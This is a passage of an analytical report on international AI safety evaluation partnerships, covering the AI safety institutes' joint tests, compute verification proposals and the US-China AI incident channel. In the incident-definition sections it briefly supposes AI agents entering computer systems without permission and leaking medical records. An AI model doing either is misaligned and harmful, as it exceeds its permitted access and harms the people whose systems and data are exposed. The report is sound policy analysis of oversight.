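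The guidance tells evaluators to check an automated judge against human decisions on a representative sample, as the second and third exercises had done. It also recommends comparing early results with the developer's published scores to make sure nothing is badly wrong. The published scores work a little like a certified reference material in a VAMAS comparison, but agreement with them is less reassuring because developers want their models to do well.

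The document leaves out much of what the members had tested together. It does not cover agents, the subject of the third exercise, or tests of safeguards, the main subject of the second. It also does not cover how to interpret results. Two governments could therefore follow it exactly, get the same score and disagree about whether the model is too dangerous to release. The Group of Scientific Experts likewise left interpretation to governments.

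It is also hard to tell how much the exercises contributed to the guidance. NAAIMES says that the guidance developed from members' work, but none of the 27 items in the guidance's bibliography is a report on a joint exercise. The text builds most heavily on NIST AI 800-2, a draft guide from the American standards institute. Some lessons could have reached the authors through colleagues who took part, which is plausible because the rule on comparability fits the pilot closely. But professional model testers could have reached many of the same conclusions without the exercises.

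### Whether anyone follows it

*Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, presented the guidance to Australian readers on 24 July and said that the country's AI Safety Institute had contributed to it. This endorsement by a member brings the guidance close to the second level of convergence, home policy, but does not show that Australian evaluators now work differently. The institutes' solo reports would provide better evidence. The Network could claim some influence on home practice if the institutes rarely set questions aside for the final result in their 2024 reports, but routinely did so in their 2027 reports and cited the guidance as the reason.

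So far, there is more evidence that members use one another's tools in joint work. The cybersecurity strand used Inspect, a British program for testing models, and an American version of one set of challenges, although the American institute did not take part. The guidance also cites a joint paper by the British and American institutes on how to analyse records of AI tests. But these two institutes had cooperated closely since the pilot, so they may not be typical of the other eight members.

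Members have answered some of the open questions individually. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), Singapore wrote about testing whole systems, France about what to prioritise when money and time are short, and Canada about what to disclose. Canada's answer, ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, belongs to a series that also includes a post from the EU's AI Office. The Canadian institute favours as much openness as possible but would withhold sensitive material, such as data on biological weapons. These papers may eventually lead to common rules, but so far the Network has not asked its members to follow them.

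### Who ran the tests

A country can take part in joint testing without learning to run a test alone. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines this by recording what each member did in the three published exercises. It distinguishes authority over what to test and how from authority over the computers and model access that a test needs. The pilot's published report names only the three lead institutes, but more detail is available on the other two exercises.

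| Member | Second exercise, February 2025 | Third exercise, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Led the multilingual strand and ran its main tests | Led the strand on fraud and leaks and ran its main tests |
| United Kingdom | Led a cybersecurity strand and ran its tests | Led the cybersecurity strand and ran tests |
| Japan | Co-led the multilingual strand and ran some tests | Translated, annotated and analysed |
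| Australia | Ran its own tests in Mandarin | Ran cybersecurity tests |
| France | Annotated and supplied a benchmark | Contributed tasks and ran its own variations |
| South Korea | Translated and annotated | Ran its own variations |
| EU AI Office | Commented on plans and analysis | Ran cybersecurity tests |
| Canada | Translated, annotated and analysed | Translated, annotated and analysed |
| Kenya | Annotated and analysed | Wrote ten new tasks, translated, annotated and analysed |
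| United States | Commented on the cybersecurity analysis | Did not take part |

In every exercise, the institutes that led the work also ran models. Kenya's role in the design grew considerably. In the second exercise it annotated and analysed responses in Kiswahili. In the third it wrote ten tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, and the simulated tools for them, so the common test included risks that mattered to Kenya. But Singapore ran the Kenyan tasks on its own platform and supplied the scoring guide, and Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya running a model in any of the exercises.

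Adan and colleagues classify this as "extractive collaboration", in which outsiders control the resources and most of the design. The label seems too harsh for the third exercise. Kenyan researchers chose the subjects of their tasks and co-authored the report. There is no record of Canada running models either, though it is a much richer country. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell from the documents whether either country chose its role, and that reports may describe the leaders' work more fully than everyone else's. They also acknowledge that their definition of independence partly includes being able to run tests, so the two are connected to some extent by definition.

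Their records also support a more optimistic reading. Three members ran models in the pilot, four in the second exercise and six in the third. France, South Korea and the EU's AI Office all moved from supporting roles to running tests within a few months. Taking part may have helped them, but they were also building up their institutes at home. Japan moved from running tests to a supporting role.

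Kenya's position still puts it at a practical disadvantage. Kiswahili was among the languages in which the automated judges were least reliable, and the Kenyan annotators, who were well placed to notice this, did not control the judges. To find out whether a newer model handled its phishing tasks more safely, Kenya would need its own access to the model and enough computing power to repeat the test. Adan and colleagues recommend that each participant have direct access to models and lead at least one part of an exercise. This would also improve the science, since several institutes could then check the leader's results, as they did in the pilot.

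### Whose methods became common

The common methods mostly came from three members. Singapore wrote the annotation guides and ran its tests on Moonshot, its own testing program. Britain supplied Inspect and a statistical method for estimating the effect of each setting. The United States provided the version of the hacking challenges used in the third exercise, and its draft guide shaped much of the 2026 document. That document's bibliography lists government publications from these three countries and the European Union, but none from the other six members.

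Krasner would expect the best-equipped partners to set the standard, though here, as with graphene, they also did much of the work. Neither of the two testing programs, Moonshot and Inspect, has replaced the other. The pilot used both so that members could discuss how to make them work together. Almost two years later, the guidance still recommends both as examples, without recommending that anyone switch. This avoids a dispute between Singapore and Britain, and it causes few problems as long as evaluators record their settings and score answers in the same way.

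The Network's membership probably made it easier to agree on scoring and transparency, because most of the ten members are wealthy countries that already cooperate closely on other matters. China is not a member, although its companies build advanced models and its national metrology institute took part in the graphene comparison. The Network tested models in Mandarin without a Chinese institute, and in Hindi and Telugu without an Indian one. The members' agreement therefore gives little indication of what would happen if governments that trust each other less tested the same model.

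*AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (Finlay, 2026) proposes linking the institutes to the United Nations' new scientific panel on AI, whose 40 researchers come from many regions. Finlay, who heads the non-profit Partnership on AI, hopes this would make the choice of what to measure more global. The link could bring Chinese and Indian views into the discussion, but it would not by itself let more countries run the tests, because the panel's role is to assess evidence.

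## What the record implies for AI research partnerships

No AI research partnership has run long enough to show whether it changes its partners' norms. The case for any design therefore rests on analogies with earlier programmes, which may not hold where AI is different. Three designs have advocates: a central laboratory modelled on CERN, joint work between rival countries on a few safety problems, and a looser partnership whose members keep their own methods and values.

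### How AI differs from earlier subjects

Six features seem to have affected how much partners in earlier programmes came to agree. The table's last column describes research on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models.

| | CERN experiments | Human Genome Project | Test-ban seismology | Climate model comparison | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Member states and the participating institutes | Two funders paid for 90 per cent of the human sequencing | Each government, with much American money | Each modelling group's own funders | Mostly private companies |
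| Do partners need each other's results? | Yes | Partly, since the two main funders could have managed alone | Yes | Yes, for the comparison | Rarely to build a model, but often to check a test or learn of an incident |
| Commercial secrecy | Low | Moderate, because of patents | Low | Low | High |
| Military value | Low | Low | High | Low | High |
| Speed of change | Slow | Fast | Slow | Slow | Very fast |
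| Can partners observe compliance? | Yes, inside each experiment | Yes, in public databases | Mostly, since missing data are noticeable | Yes, in the published files | Poorly |

AI has military value, as seismology did, and is subject to more commercial secrecy than the genome project was. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes a belief that the first country to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do most cognitive work as well as people, might dominate the world. It also points out that AI, unlike planes or missiles, "escapes easy counting". So a government may be unable to tell whether its partner is keeping an agreement or pulling ahead.

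Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, is more hopeful about observation because training the largest models takes huge data centres and specialised chips. Many steps in making those chips involve only one to three companies, whereas each export-controlled nuclear good has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. He describes a proposal to send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that failed to respond in time might be in use for an undeclared training run.

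Both views could be right, because an inspector can count chips without learning what a model can do or how carefully its developers test it. The record suggests that partners could enforce a rule about the size of training runs more easily than a norm of caution. But even that rule depends on large models continuing to need concentrated computing power. Belfield concedes that his proposals would be much less compelling if better algorithms made training cheaper or developers learned to spread it across many sites.

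### A central laboratory

In 2017 the psychologist Gary Marcus proposed CERN as a model for international AI research. In February 2025 the European Commission announced €20 billion for AI "gigafactories", large computing centres, and called the partnership "akin to a CERN for AI". That November it launched a pilot of RAISE, a virtual institute intended to pool computing power, data and researchers for using AI in science.

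Belfield sets out a more centralised version, in which the United States, its allies and AI companies would train frontier models together at highly secure sites. They would begin with a pilot project, invest more if it went well and then absorb the remaining frontier projects. Agreements with adversaries would come last. He thinks such a project would be safer and more legitimate than one run by a single company or country.

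The comparison with CERN relies on several premises:

- Frontier research costs more than most partners can pay alone.
- Researchers at the laboratory would depend on one another's work.
- Private companies would join or stop competing with it.
- Working together would make the partners more careful, including in their other work.

The premise about cost is plausible for most countries. In 2024 Belfield thought that by 2030 a single training run could use 10,000 times as much computation as training GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, did. The data centre would draw 5 gigawatts, and the total investment would be hundreds of billions of dollars, many times the cost of CERN's collider. But the United States and its largest companies could perhaps afford this without help. If so, the Human Genome Project is the better precedent, because its two main funders could credibly threaten to leave a country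 out, and we should expect the strongest partner to write most of the rules.

Belfield proposes access to advanced chips as the main incentive for joining. This is conditional funding with chips in place of money, so it should produce compliance with project rules. It might also change members' domestic policies if the supply of chips depended on those policies. The genome project gives little reason to expect more than that, since Germany changed its data policy only for the laboratories that risked exclusion.

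CERN's customs of collective authorship and internal review grew out of the physicists' dependence on one detector. An AI gigafactory would create much less dependence if separate teams used it to train their own models, because they would share only a building, an electricity supply and perhaps some rules about booking time.

The analogy is weakest on commercial competition. No company was racing CERN to find the Higgs boson. The genome project had a commercial rival, Celera, but the rivalry strengthened the project's commitment to releasing data. Competition would probably make an AI laboratory less willing to release a powerful model, because publishing it would give it to competitors and could help attackers.

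A central laboratory also need not be international. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, considers how the American government might reduce the risks of a project it alone controlled. Her safeguards include a board with the legal power to stop training, emergency pauses that technical staff could trigger, and a protected way for them to dissent. She takes no position on whether such a project should exist. These safeguards might well work, but planners would have to write them beforehand and Congress would have to give the board its authority. She does not rely on researchers developing careful habits by working together. Even this national project would seek foreign partners, though only on standards for verifying that countries comply with limits on AI.

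### Rivals and selected safety problems

Verification is also a popular subject among people who want rivals to cooperate. In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), Ben Bucknall and colleagues note that American and Chinese researchers already work together on AI, and ask which kinds of safety research could advance dangerous abilities, expose sensitive information or give a partner an opportunity to do harm. They conclude that verification methods and shared protocols may be suitable for cooperation. Tests of whether a model could help someone build a biological or nuclear weapon are riskier, because they involve information that governments keep secret.

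This design assumes that both sides would lose from an accident, that some research reduces the danger without helping a rival, and that partners can keep this research separate from the rest. Test-ban seismology supports all three premises, since Soviet and American experts developed a network together while their governments were still testing weapons. The separation is harder to maintain in AI because a good test for a model's dangerous abilities may show how to bring them out, whereas a better seismometer does not help anyone build a better bomb.

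The *Singapore Consensus* (2025) makes a similar case by analogy with aviation. Boeing and Airbus compete to sell aircraft but share safety information, because an accident harms the whole industry. It suggests that AI developers could likewise share carefully defined risk thresholds, which mark the point at which a model needs extra precautions. The analogy helps explain why competitors would share safety information, but it leaves out the regulators. Aircraft makers need official certification and would struggle to hide a crash, while an AI company can often keep a near miss to itself.

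*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) examines the same problem between American companies. These companies could test one another's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in a 2025 pilot, share reports of incidents and near misses, or agree to pause development if a model crossed a danger threshold. But competition law may treat an agreed pause as a restriction on output, and some technical exchanges as the sharing of commercially sensitive information. Felstead argues that even the possibility of a lawsuit can deter useful cooperation, and proposes legal exemptions and clearer guidance.

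He also expects joint work to give each company a stake in the others' commitment to safety. The evidence for this is mixed. Companies that expect to cooperate repeatedly have a reason to keep their promises, but only if they can find out when somebody breaks one. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has an agreement on sharing information, but Felstead notes that very few details of how it works are public. The surveys of earlier collaborations also found that partners who had worked together before trusted each other no more than new partners did.

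#### Agreeing on an agenda

The Singapore Consensus is evidence that American and Chinese scientists can agree on what to study in AI safety. It is weaker evidence that they can already cooperate on it, although people sometimes cite it as proof. A committee of eight drafted the text from earlier lists of research priorities and revised it after several rounds of comments. More than 100 people from 11 countries discussed a draft in Singapore on 26 April 2025. They came from organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, but contributed as individuals. When scientists met again in May 2026, they put more emphasis on preparing society for accidents and misuse.

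Such a meeting is a conference, so it falls outside the definition of a joint research programme. People who think AI safety unimportant were also presumably less likely to attend. The text covers technical research but not policy, and it lists definitions without presenting them as better than anyone else's. Two scientists could therefore both endorse research on "alignment" while disagreeing about whose values a model should follow.

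An agenda can still help funders choose projects and scientists find partners. But a participant gives up little by endorsing one, and many disagreements appear only when people try to do the work. For example, the institutes in the 2024 pilot discovered that their programs marked answers differently only when they ran their test.

### A partnership that keeps its partners' differences

The idea of *plurality* comes from writers who worry that AI research is already too uniform. In *How AI Fails Us* (2021), Divya Siddarth, Daron Acemoglu, Danielle Allen and four colleagues criticise the pursuit of autonomous machines that outperform people. They argue that this pursuit concentrates power in an engineering elite and treats intelligence as something a machine has by itself, when much of it is social. They want researchers and funders to support a plurality of approaches that help people cooperate,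 and cite Wikipedia and Taiwan's digital democracy as successes.

Glen Weyl, one of the seven, and Audrey Tang, formerly Taiwan's digital minister, develop the idea in *Plurality* (2024), which they wrote with many other contributors. They use "plurality" to mean technology that helps people cooperate across social and cultural differences. They see diversity as a source of progress that can also cause conflict, and they want technology to bring out its benefits.

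So plurality means more to these writers than tolerating disagreement. But neither work is mainly about research partnerships between governments, so applying the idea to them takes some extrapolation. A partnership based on plurality would keep its members' different methods and values, and standardise only what they need to work together. Someone could support such a partnership without accepting Siddarth and colleagues' criticism of autonomous AI. Siddarth and colleagues might object to a partnership of ten governments that all pursued the same kind of AI and differed only in how they tested it.

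The design rests on premises that earlier programmes support to different degrees:

- Partners can cooperate before they agree on values. Hospitals that use the Global Alliance's codes for genomic data do this while following their own national laws.
- Different methods help to expose mistakes. ATLAS and CMS keep their analyses separate for this reason, and climate models that borrow one another's code give less independent evidence.
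- A common format favours nobody. The record is less kind to this premise, since NPL's guide supplied the graphene protocol and three governments supplied most of the common methods for AI testing.
- The differences that remain do not harm people outside the partnership. The studies of Uyghur DNA are a warning here, because partners could accept the same consent form without asking whether anyone had been free to refuse.

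Weyl and Tang's favourite precedent is the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, which let universities with incompatible computers exchange data through common protocols. It shows how much can depend on a narrow standard. But an American military research agency paid for the network and much of the computing research at its early sites, so conditional funding also helped bring those sites to agree.

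### Sharing logs but not definitions of harm

Suppose two government institutes give the same AI model the same 100 prompts. They agree on a test format, which fixes the prompts, the settings and a set of labels for what a response contains. Each keeps a log of the model's version and full responses. Each also publishes its results together with its own definition of harm, and warns the other about serious incidents. The labels are supposed to describe a response without judging it. The results might look like this:

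| What the response contains | Number | Institute 1 | Institute 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions for breaking into a computer | 12 | Harmful | Harmful |
| A private person's medical details | 10 | Harmful | Acceptable |
| Mockery of a head of state | 8 | Acceptable | Harmful |
| None of these | 70 | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| **Total harmful** | | **22** | **20** |

Suppose Institute 2 first reported 26 harmful responses. When the institutes compare their logs, they find that Institute 2's program had cut six refusals down to their first lines, which repeated the user's question, and labelled them as hacking instructions. Correcting this lowers the count to 20. With the shared format, the institutes have resolved a disagreement that could otherwise have looked like a difference in values.

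The corrected totals are only two points apart, but the institutes still disagree about 18 responses, the ten with medical details and the eight with mockery. If they published only the totals, a reader might conclude that their standards were nearly the same. With the labelled log, Institute 1 can apply its own definition to Institute 2's test and get 22 without relying on anyone else's judgement of harm. The test-ban network likewise let governments draw their own conclusions from common data.

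Some disagreements will reappear in the labels. One annotator may count a famous singer's broken leg as private medical information, while another thinks anything already in the newspapers is public. The institutes can write a clearer rule, or record both answers and report how much the total depends on the choice.

Even good logs leave other disagreements unresolved. The institutes have not settled whether a model should mock heads of state, or how many hacking instructions make it too dangerous to release. A company that sells the model in both countries may also face incompatible demands, even if it knows exactly where they conflict.

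The warning about serious incidents is harder, because somebody has to decide what counts as serious. If each institute used only its own definition, Institute 2 might not report an AI agent that had leaked thousands of medical records from the other country. The institutes could instead report anything that either considered harmful, which would cover 30 responses in this test, but then Institute 1 might help a foreign government find people who had used AI to mock its leader.

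A narrower solution is to list events that both partners must report, such as an agent entering a computer system without permission. The partners would then share a definition of a reportable event but keep separate definitions of harm. Even this design needs some agreement on substance, which the partners would have to negotiate before an incident gave one of them a reason to stay silent.

Partners would also need to know whether the logs were complete. When one country's seismic station goes offline, others can still record an explosion, but only one institute might have the log of a test on a secret model. Partners can check each other by repeating a random sample of prompts, but only if both can access the same version of the model.

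### Whether partners would standardise only trivia

One objection is that such a partnership would agree on file formats and avoid everything important. The record partly supports this. The test-ban experts put off the question of how to identify an explosion, and the International Network's guidance does not cover how to interpret results. Diplomats could also present a common form as progress and feel less pressure to discuss the dangers.

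Small technical choices can have large effects. The coding errors in the Network's pilot, for instance, could have led governments to argue about a difference that did not exist. Technical work can also be ready when politics changes, as the seismologists' network was when treaty negotiations began.

This reply is persuasive only if the common rules sometimes require partners to reveal things they would rather keep private. Seismologists had to do this when they shared waveforms, but not when they changed message headings. In AI, sharing full logs and reporting one's own failures would be more like sharing waveforms. One way to judge a partnership after two years would be to count the incidents each member had reported from its own country's models. If members had reported only incidents from other countries' models, the sceptic would have a good case.

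The objection also applies to the other designs. A central laboratory could standardise its entrance passes without changing its members' weapons programmes. But a plurality-based partnership openly accepts limited agreement, so its members may have less reason to extend that agreement.

### The US-China dialogue

The most important current attempt at cooperation between rivals began in trade talks between China and the United States. On 24 September 2026, China's commerce ministry said that the two countries had held their first dialogue on AI at the latest round of economic consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Two days later, after a summit in Washington, both governments announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Wu (2026) reports in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* that the summit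 brought no major breakthroughs, though some experts considered such steps important for preventing problems from escalating.

The United States and China announced the same AI dialogue under different names. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts. The White House called it the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using President Trump's preferred term for AI, while the Chinese text called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* notes that the White House even said the leaders had agreed on the American wording. The two governments could apparently announce a shared channel while keeping their own vocabulary.

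They will have more trouble if they leave "incident" undefined. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports several suggestions for what it might cover. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks a likely trigger is an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. An agent that broke into a government website but damaged nothing might count as an incident under Triolo's description but not Chan's. Triolo adds that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other.

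The experts VOA consulted did not expect the governments to discuss technological cooperation. But in early November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected an exchange of best practices for testing advanced models before their release. On 10 November, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said there had been talks at a technical level but nothing to announce (IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio*). An exchange of practices would still fall short of joint research, because each side could describe its methods without trying them on the same model.

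Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for coordination against AI safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reports that the Chinese account of the meeting also promised greater cooperation on AI.

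The next day Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks included this. The officials could later disagree about what the leaders had accepted, much as those present in Bermuda remembered the vote on data release differently. Even a written version would need to define involvement, because a commander with ten seconds to approve a machine's recommendation is involved in the decision but may have little control over it.

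In the same week, the United States tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought the limits threatened the improvement in relations. The limits also affect the kind of partnership the two countries could have, because Belfield's plan uses access to chips as a reward for accepting common rules. But Bessent said China was ordering few of the H200 chips it could still buy under licence, because it was trying to build its own. If he is right, the United States has less to offer, and the threat of exclusion that worked in the genome project would be weaker here.

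A joint test would therefore have to appeal to both sides for its own sake. They could begin with a model that anyone can download, as the American, British and Singaporean institutes did in 2024, so neither would have to reveal a secret one. If both ran the same 100 prompts and exchanged full logs, they would learn which disagreements came from mistakes in the test and which came from different ideas of harm. They could also try their definition of an incident on past cases before needing it in a crisis.
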